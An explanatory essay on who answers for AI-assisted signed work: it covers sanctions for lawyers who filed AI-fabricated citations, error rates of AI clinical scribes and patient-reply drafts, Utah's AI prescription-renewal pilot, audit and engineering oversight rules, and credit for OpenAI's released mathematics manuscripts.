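Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented person who signs or files a document in a US federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. They certify that, as far as they know, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims either have evidence behind them or are marked as still needing it. Judges generally ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that the citations were correct is not enough.

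In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the lawyer Ray LeFlore had signed papers accusing the other side of forgery without investigating properly. The trial judge ordered LeFlore's firm to pay $100,000, and later made LeFlore himself responsible for half. The Supreme Court held that only the individual signer could be punished. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the signing rule was meant to "bring home to the individual signer his personal, nondelegable responsibility". A signer states that they have applied their own judgement to the document, so they can't leave that judgement to a partner or a trusted subordinate.

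Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that firms would monitor their lawyers better if judges could penalise the firms too. Rule 11 now largely reflects this view, making a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The signer's own duty has not changed.

In England and Wales, the equivalent duty comes from lawyers' professional obligations to the court and does not depend on a signature. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and both barristers and solicitors may put forward only arguments that are properly arguable. In Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey (2025), the High Court considered two cases together, one involving a barrister who had cited five cases that did not exist and the other a solicitor who had relied on AI research done by his own client. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against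 authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

### Five signatures and no check

The first well-known American case was Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that when challenged, they stood by the decisions and submitted copies that also came from ChatGPT. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

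*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Kansas, shows in much more detail how a whole team can miss false citations. Lexos sued the online retailer Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's image. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Lexos's lawyers filed their reply on 7 July 2025.

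Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for over 30 years, wrote most of the brief. He asked ChatGPT for supporting case law twice. The second time, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order in Lexos's favour. He added the results without checking them and did not tell his colleagues where they came from. Some of the material went into a second brief. Seth said he had taken the shortcut because his mother and aunt were gravely ill, and that he had meant to check the citations.

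| Lawyer | Role | Before filing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Main drafter, from another firm | Used ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Joe | Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 fine and an order to introduce checking procedures |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Read neither brief and was abroad when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
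| Cooper | Local lawyer who filed the briefs | Read both but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Drafted other sections and made small edits to Seth's | No fine |

The judge found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, because each had signed or let a colleague add his name, and none had verified the citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* notes that Cooper had caught a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case. This time he relied on Seth and Doell, Doell relied on Seth's experience, and Joe and Kula relied on the division of work. When people share a task this way, each may put in less effort, an effect known as social loafing.

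Joe's firm had banned its own staff from using AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, and the firm had no procedure for checking what he sent. The judge stressed that Seth had broken the rule by failing to understand the tool and failing to check its output, not by using AI.

The errors also hurt the client, Lexos. Overstock's lawyers found them and listed them for the court, and eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected brief. The judge let it delete the false material but not replace it with new authorities, so only three of the original case citations remained.

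### Why penalties have not stopped the problem

Courts have penalised many lawyers since Mata, but the number of cases has grown quickly. In December 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the number Charlotin had identified at 690. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

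Charlotin includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. He leaves out allegations, except for some decisions by judges who may have used AI themselves, and does not try to count every fake citation. His total is therefore not a count of sanctions or lawyers.

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026 and found that people without lawyers accounted for 885 of them, or 59 per cent. These people have no licence to lose, and many cannot afford a lawyer to check their work. But entries involving American lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by that date, so people without lawyers don't account for all of the growth.

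Britain has a similar mix of lawyers and people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October. Most of those responsible represent themselves, but *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

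Greater use of AI probably explains much of the increase. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted briefs and halved the share with false citations, the number containing them would still rise by 50 per cent.

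Courts and opponents may also have become better at noticing fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weak because Charlotin's database records court decisions. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, there was no decision to find later, and few people have a reason to recheck old briefs.

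The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models. Some of it may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions, and rulings also come well after the filings they concern, seven months later in Lexos. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that false quotations and statements of law are now a common form of the problem.

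Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without penalties, so they may have some effect, but the usual fine is a weak deterrent. In Vaquill AI's analysis, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. If checking a brief takes three hours and a lawyer values that time at $900 in total, a $3,000 fine outweighs it only when the chance of paying the fine is above 30 per cent. Damage to the lawyer's reputation or licence may matter more, but only 116 of the entries recorded a professional sanction.

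The chance of a penalty may have fallen. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, reports that 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19 per cent) led to monetary sanctions, compared with 58 of 668 (9 per cent) in 2026 up to July. However, the figures include people without lawyers, and their share of the cases may have changed.

Some judges have concluded that they need to impose harsher penalties. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* describes Johnson v. Dunn (2025), in which an Alabama judge removed three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. The judge thought modest fines were no longer enough. In March 2026, another judge found that earlier sanctions had little if any effect on two lawyers, who were still not checking their citations (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Whether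 harsher penalties work better is unknown.

### What to check before signing

At a minimum, someone has to confirm that each authority exists, says what the brief claims, and is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has overturned it.

| Check | How to do it | Who may do it | What the signer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Look it up in court records or an established legal database | A paralegal, a junior lawyer or software | Opens each authority |
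| It says what the brief claims | Read the cited passage and enough around it to understand the ruling | A junior lawyer can mark the passages | Reads them and decides whether they support the argument |
| It is still good law | Use a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case | A paralegal or junior lawyer | Reads any warning and decides whether it matters |

The Lexos brief shows why the first check is not enough. The judge listed eleven groups of errors, but only one involved a case that did not exist, Hockett v. City of Topeka. Most of the others involved invented quotations from real cases or false descriptions of them. For example, the brief cited one appeal decision as support for admitting evidence from experts who had used a wrong definition, but the appeal court had approved excluding such evidence.

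The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. It also tells managers to set clear policies and supervisors to see that staff get training. Later guidance is stricter about verification. A Texas ethics opinion of February 2025 says lawyers should always verify the accuracy of generative AI output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a Florida rule that requires verification that the authorities in filings exist and are accurately cited.

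Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist tools they pay for. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools. Newer tools are probably better, but a federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk remained. The case involved errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw.

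It is less clear how much checking each signer must repeat. An appeals court held in Park v. Kim (2024) that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, which suggests that every signer should read every case. But Rule 11 itself requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a second signer might be able to rely on a colleague's documented check that the cases exist, but would still have to judge whether the law supports the argument. Simply trusting an experienced colleague, as Cooper did, does not count as an inquiry.

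This is manageable, since 20 authorities at ten minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes. A lawyer who runs out of time can ask the court for an extension. The Lexos judge indicated that Seth's family circumstances would have justified one.

A brief can pass all three checks without containing any of the lawyer's own thinking. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes signed documents that reflected no real understanding of the case, and notes that such a lack of understanding is much harder to prove than a fake citation. A signer should be able to explain, without the AI, why each argument is there and how the other side will respond to it.

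If a filing still contains a false citation, the lawyer should tell the court and the other side immediately. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

### Whether it is fair to sanction supervisors

Joe and Kula argued that they should not be sanctioned because they had no reason to think Seth had used AI. That would be a good defence if the judge had punished them for inventing the citations, but their fault was certifying documents they had not read. They had full control over that, since they could have left their names off. They would have been just as much at fault if every citation had been correct and nobody had found out.

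Doell's case is more troubling. The judge accepted that Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position", because nobody expected him to review the legal arguments of a much more senior lawyer. He had little practical power to refuse. The judge did not fine him but publicly found that he had broken the rule. That finding could harm a junior lawyer's career more than a $3,000 fine would harm Joe's.

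Courts disagree about local lawyers such as Cooper, who often receive a brief just before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but not the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also fined only the lawyer who had drafted the document, although it found both lawyers in breach. Leniency is understandable, because the client may lose its chance to respond if a local lawyer refuses to file on the last day. But local lawyers can insist in advance on receiving drafts a few days early, and those who never do have accepted the risk.

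Supervisors who neither read nor sign a brief can also face sanctions. In Mattox v. Product Innovations Research (2025), an Oklahoma judge imposed a $2,000 fine on a lawyer on the case who had not signed the filing and a $1,000 fine on one who had signed without reviewing it. Sanctioning a supervisor can be fair if the supervisor gave the work to someone overloaded or never arranged for anyone to check it. It would be unfair if the firm had trained its lawyers and required a documented check, and a lawyer had falsified that check. In Ayinde, the High Court similarly warned that in future cases it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical measures to prevent such errors.

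## Signing clinical notes, audit reports and engineering documents

A lawyer can check a brief long after someone else drafted it, because the cases it cites are still there to read. Other professionals sign documents that are harder to check afterwards. A clinical note describes a conversation that is over, and an audit report rests on thousands of records, most of which the signer has never seen. An engineer's seal certifies both what a design contains and how the engineer produced it.

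### Clinical notes

After seeing a patient, a doctor writes a note of what the patient reported, what the examination showed, what the doctor thinks is wrong and what should happen next. Other clinicians use the note to decide on treatment, and insurers and courts may rely on it too. By signing it, the doctor attests that it accurately records the visit.

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a phone or computer recording of the visit. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model picks out the medically relevant parts and arranges them under the usual headings. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that doctors in one cardiology clinic spent about 30 per cent less time on documentation per visit and could look at the patient instead of a keyboard.

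The same clinic's scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Anyone reading the note would notice these errors. After a patient described their cancer history, the scribe also added a line advising them to continue chemotherapy. That error is easier to miss because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

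Published error rates for AI scribes are hard to compare because some researchers count only false statements while others include omissions. *Beyond human ears* (2025) mentions studies with hallucination rates of around 1 to 3 per cent. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) tested six scribes for primary care and found that all of them left something out at least once, although it rated the notes from three "excellent".

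*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2 per cent, with 36 incorrect entries and 10 omissions. Nine of the incorrect entries were dates of birth, but another recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. At that rate, if errors fell at random, nearly half of all 30-item histories would contain at least one error.

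Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. The doctor has to remember the conversation and notice what is missing from the note. A doctor can do this straight after the visit, but probably not when signing twenty notes in the evening.

Some errors are impossible for the signer to catch. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) used simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in translating the patient's words, one scribe reproduced eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language could not have noticed these mistakes during the visit, so by signing the note, the doctor can vouch only for what they were able to understand.

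Much of the evidence about checking comes from the people who do it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it, and the study relied on them to audit their own notes. A doctor who overlooks an omission when signing may well overlook it again in the audit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) used a more structured approach. For that project, 31 doctors checked 356 of 7,545 notes for four types of error and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause. The project also analysed vendor-reported data on how much doctors had edited the drafts, but a low figure could mean either that the drafts were good or that doctors hadn't read them.

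### Replies to patients' messages

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and researchers have directly tested whether they catch errors in the drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers recorded whether the doctors removed them before sending the replies.

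According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75 per cent) missed each error. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. In roughly another 30 per cent of cases, they must have edited the draft but left the error in, so edits are weak evidence that someone checked a draft. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

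Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies a week for a group of clinics, and the doctors use all of them. In a 2024 study of GPT-4 by Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, 7 per cent of drafts would have been unsafe if sent unedited. At that rate, the clinics would have 70 unsafe drafts a week, and if doctors missed 70 per cent of them, 49 would reach patients. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but even if only 1 per cent of drafts were unsafe, seven a week would reach patients at the same miss rate.

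The real number could be higher, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty and people tend to become less watchful when faults are rare. It could also be lower, because doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 per cent of the drafts they received. If the clinics' doctors did the same, and used unsafe drafts as readily as safe ones, about ten unsafe replies would get through each week instead of 49.

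Lack of time probably explains many of the misses. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024) reports that primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. That is long enough to see that a reply is fluent and polite, but rarely long enough to compare it with the patient's record. These doctors have the knowledge to find an error and the authority to correct it, but not enough time to check for it. Checking properly could use up the time the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that used 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and tested drafts from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

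### Renewing prescriptions without a signature

Utah is testing prescription renewals that nobody signs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that since January 2026 residents have been able to use Doctronic, an AI service, to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. The law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah can set some rules aside for a trial.

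The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets terms for an AI that renews prescriptions. The AI verifies the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the old label or bottle, and checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, and it passes complicated cases to a doctor.

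Human review shrinks in stages:

1. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. They check every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Nonalgorithmic and IT Brief UK describe the first limit as 250 for each group of medicines, which would keep doctors involved for much longer. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order but that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to state records that Nonalgorithmic cites.

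During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. They would therefore have refused or changed about one in eleven of those renewals. Doctronic has since claimed 97 per cent agreement and no adverse events. All these figures come from the company or its own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fair standard for judging it, and most disagreements involved mild risks. But in the third stage, at least nine out of ten renewals will go through without a doctor seeing them, so only a pharmacist or the patient could catch a mistake in them.

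Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledges. The American College of Physicians also objected, arguing that a renewal request can reveal that a patient's condition is getting worse. But it can do so only if somebody questions the patient, and Doctronic claims in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Where that is true, the doctor's signature was already close to a formality, and an AI that questions every patient might be an improvement. The independent evaluation may help to settle whether it is.

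The agreement makes it fairly clear who is liable if a wrong renewal harms a patient. Doctronic is fully responsible for running and monitoring the service, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. IT Brief UK reports that the company has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, and quotes Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk".

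A renewal can still carry a doctor's name. The state has promised not to discipline a "named prescriber" who only lends their name to a renewal and never deals with the patient, but this does not protect the doctor from a lawsuit. It would be unfair to punish someone who decided nothing, but the name then misleads anyone who takes it as a sign that a doctor considered the case. Putting the company's name there would be more honest. The question affects more than one company, because *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three further pilots, run by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

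### Audit reports

The engagement partner, who leads an audit, is responsible for the opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Junior staff have long done most of the testing, usually on samples, so the partner isn't expected to have read every invoice. The partner is responsible for planning, supervising and reviewing the work well enough to support the opinion, which is more like owning a batch of decisions than approving each one.

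The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standards, the partner in charge of an audit can share supervision with other team members but remains responsible for the audit. The team's records must show an experienced outside auditor what the team did, who did it, who reviewed it and when. The record of who did the work is less informative when an agent did it, because an inspector can ask a junior accountant why an invoice looked suspicious but has no similar way to check an agent's explanation.

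The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents in March 2026. The Financial Reporting Council's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator in the world. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four things that can give a firm confidence in an AI's output:

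- how the firm designs and develops the system
- certification
- staff education and governance
- human review and oversight

The factsheet leaves the amount of testing and output review to professional judgement, so a firm could presumably test a system heavily and read less of its output. This is sensible for an agent that does the same narrow task thousands of times, but riskier for one that decides how to approach each client. The firm's people remain accountable either way, a point the FRC stressed, according to Hinks's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026). *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends starting with the worked examples because the document takes time to digest.

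American auditors have less guidance. Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, says that the PCAOB has issued no AI-specific standard or staff guidance, but that existing standards still apply and the audit team remains responsible. CalCPA, California's accountancy society, notes that recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis explicitly exclude AI. When PCAOB staff interviewed firms in 2024, most were using generative AI for tasks such as drafting memos and looking up policies.

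At the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member speaking in a personal capacity said firms were using AI to assess complete sets of accounting entries, and asked whether the regulator would lead or "continue to lag behind". Until the PCAOB writes specific rules, firms may learn what is acceptable only when inspectors criticise them.

A partner can still do what the opinion requires, but only if the team tests items the agent did not flag. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 invoices and marks 40 as suspicious. Staff who check only those 40 learn how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it misses errors. If they also check a random 100 of the other 4,960 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the unflagged invoices are wrong. Nearly 150 could still be wrong, which might be acceptable if each is for $50 but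 not if each is for $50,000.

### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte Australia's partial refund to the Australian government in October 2025 was for consulting work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had asked Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, and no engagement partner gave an opinion on anyone's accounts. The case can be mistaken for a failed audit because Deloitte is one of the world's largest audit firms and City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls the job an "independent assurance review".

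Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025, and its errors came to light in August. According to Paoli (2025), they included references to academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte returned just over A$97,000 of the price of about A$440,000, or about 22 per cent.

In a letter of apology to the department from chief executive Joanne Gorton, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a review process, and someone released the report without following it. Gorton mentions action under internal policies but does not identify that person. When American lawyers file invented quotations, a judge can sanction the individual signers under Rule 11, but a consulting client can usually get only what its contract allows. Anyone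 who commissions such a report should therefore ask which person will check its sources before delivery.

### Engineering documents

In the United States, licensed engineers seal plans and reports to certify that they had "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing a finished drawing, however carefully, does not count as responsible charge if the engineer took no part in the design.

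State rules are similar. North Carolina's, as summarised by NCDOT, the state's transport department, require engineers to have full professional knowledge of the work and authority to change or reject it throughout its development, and to be able to answer questions about their decisions. In its 2025 guidelines on AI, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors says that an engineer remains fully responsible however much of the work an AI did. To demonstrate responsible charge, it also requires detailed records, including calculations and the AI's input and output data.

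The NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. "Engineer A" has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and also has to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A is technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has just retired. Engineer A uses AI to draft the report, checks the key facts against journal articles and seals it. Engineer A produces the plans with a new AI drafting tool, having never used it, and gives them only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

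The board held that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control because of the thorough check, but criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's confidential information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that Engineer A committed a violation by sealing the designs and handing them over without having kept responsible charge, but it did not object to using AI for them.

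This is hard to reconcile with the NSPE's own definition. If reviewing a document after someone else has prepared it is never enough, a thorough check should not have made the report acceptable. The board would probably answer that Engineer A did more than review the report, having monitored the site for over a year, gathered the client's information and refined the draft through several prompts. The board compares an AI to an intern: the engineer should give it guidelines and constraints, then challenge and understand its recommendations before accepting them. An engineer who gives an agent one sentence and comes back to a complete set of plans has skipped the guidelines and constraints, even if every dimension is right.

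Engineers can meet the standard by dividing the work into stages. For a pumping station, an engineer could specify the flow rates, safety margins and applicable regulations, then approve a layout before the agent draws anything in detail, and recalculate the most critical loads independently. This slows the agent down somewhat, but it leaves a record of decisions that an engineer who only looked at the final drawings could not produce.

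The NSPE board gives ethical guidance and cannot take away an engineer's licence, but state boards can revoke one, restrict what the engineer may work on, or order a new examination.

### Comparing the signatures

An outsider can look for the following evidence of checking in each profession. The evidence varies in strength, and a doctor's checking is the hardest to verify because little of it leaves a trace.

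| Document | What the signer certifies | What the signer must check personally | Possible penalty | Evidence that checking happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | It is an accurate record of the visit | The whole draft, against a fresh memory of the visit | Discipline by a licensing board, or a malpractice claim | Signing soon after the visit, corrections of substance, and results on planted errors |
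| Audit report | The audit supports the opinion on the accounts | The main judgements, and whether supervision and testing were adequate | A fine or a ban from auditing | Working papers showing who tested what, including items the agent did not flag |
| Engineering document | The engineer had responsible charge of the work | The constraints, the main decisions during design, and the final result | Restricted practice, a new examination or loss of the licence | Dated decisions, independent calculations and rejected drafts |

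## Crediting and disclosing an agent's work

An engineer's seal shows who answers for a design, even if other people drew parts of it. With a research paper, readers could usually assume that its named authors had done the work, deserved the credit for it and would answer for its errors. When an agent does much of the work, readers can no longer infer all three from a single list of names.

Journals had trouble assigning responsibility for papers before AI. By the 1990s, many medical papers had so many authors that few of them could vouch for the whole paper. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed that journals replace authors with "contributors", whose tasks the paper would list, and "guarantors", who would answer for all of it. An AI agent easily fits the role of contributor, since it can produce an analysis or a proof, but it cannot be a guarantor because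 it cannot answer for the work.

Credit both rewards people and shows readers where an idea came from. An agent has no career to advance, but readers still need to know what it did, and the people whose ideas it used deserve the reward.

### Why journals refuse to list AI as an author

Many medical journals follow the *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The January 2026 update has a new section on AI. Under these recommendations, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. An agent can contribute and draft, but it cannot be accountable, and Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* gives this as the reason for keeping AI off the list of authors.

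The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, gives the same reason in *Authorship and AI tools* (2023). It adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

These rules settle who answers for a paper, but they make the author list less informative about who did the work. A researcher who had an agent do the whole analysis is listed as an author, just like one who did it by hand. Journals therefore also require disclosure. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's policy adapted from the ICMJE's, tells authors to describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

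Few authors disclose their use of AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3 to 5.7 per cent of authors disclosed using AI, probably fewer than had used it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimates from a sudden rise in certain words that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model. The figures cover different journals and periods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how many authors use AI without disclosing it.

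The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, also refuses to list AI as an author. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for papers with indisputable evidence that the authors had not checked an AI's output, such as invented references or a leftover chatbot remark. The authors are banned for a year, and afterwards may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. As in the Lexos ruling, the offence is failing to check the output. For a young computer scientist, the ban may well be worse than the $3,000 fine that American lawyers typically pay.

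### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts describing full or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced them. Almost every result came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

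OpenAI did not name any person as an author, and its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists the author as "OpenAI". The mathematician Henry Wilton objects in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that refusing to name the papers' authors implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour.

A week earlier, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) had restated the usual norm that everyone listed as an author should understand the paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. If nobody at OpenAI understood a proof, listing an employee as its author would have broken that norm, so leaving names off was arguably more honest. OpenAI could still have named a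 mathematician to answer questions about each group of papers, without calling that person an author.

Wilton also objects that OpenAI did not submit the results to journals. But under the authorship rules, nobody can honestly submit a proof that no human understands. A mathematician who works through and explains one of the proofs could be the author of the explanation, but should credit the model with the discovery.

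Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted solved. If it doesn't, the theorem is true but answers a different question, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains about an earlier OpenAI release.

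OpenAI relied partly on readers to check the other results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". The warning was honest, but it left the checking to mathematicians who had never agreed to do it. A company that buys a coding agent has at least agreed by contract to check the output.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that OpenAI explained the gap in each of the three and revised another 14 manuscripts. An unnamed spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws what it can't fix. A spokesperson quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs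 commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had similarly said that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten results it released in August.

The company therefore answered quickly for the errors, and only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn. But accountability in Bovens's sense includes the possibility of consequences, and mathematicians could impose few. A person who posts a false proof risks their standing with colleagues who will later decide on their jobs and grants, whereas OpenAI's business hardly depends on any one of these papers.

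The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, calls the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Other mathematicians were mainly impressed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for one proof, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

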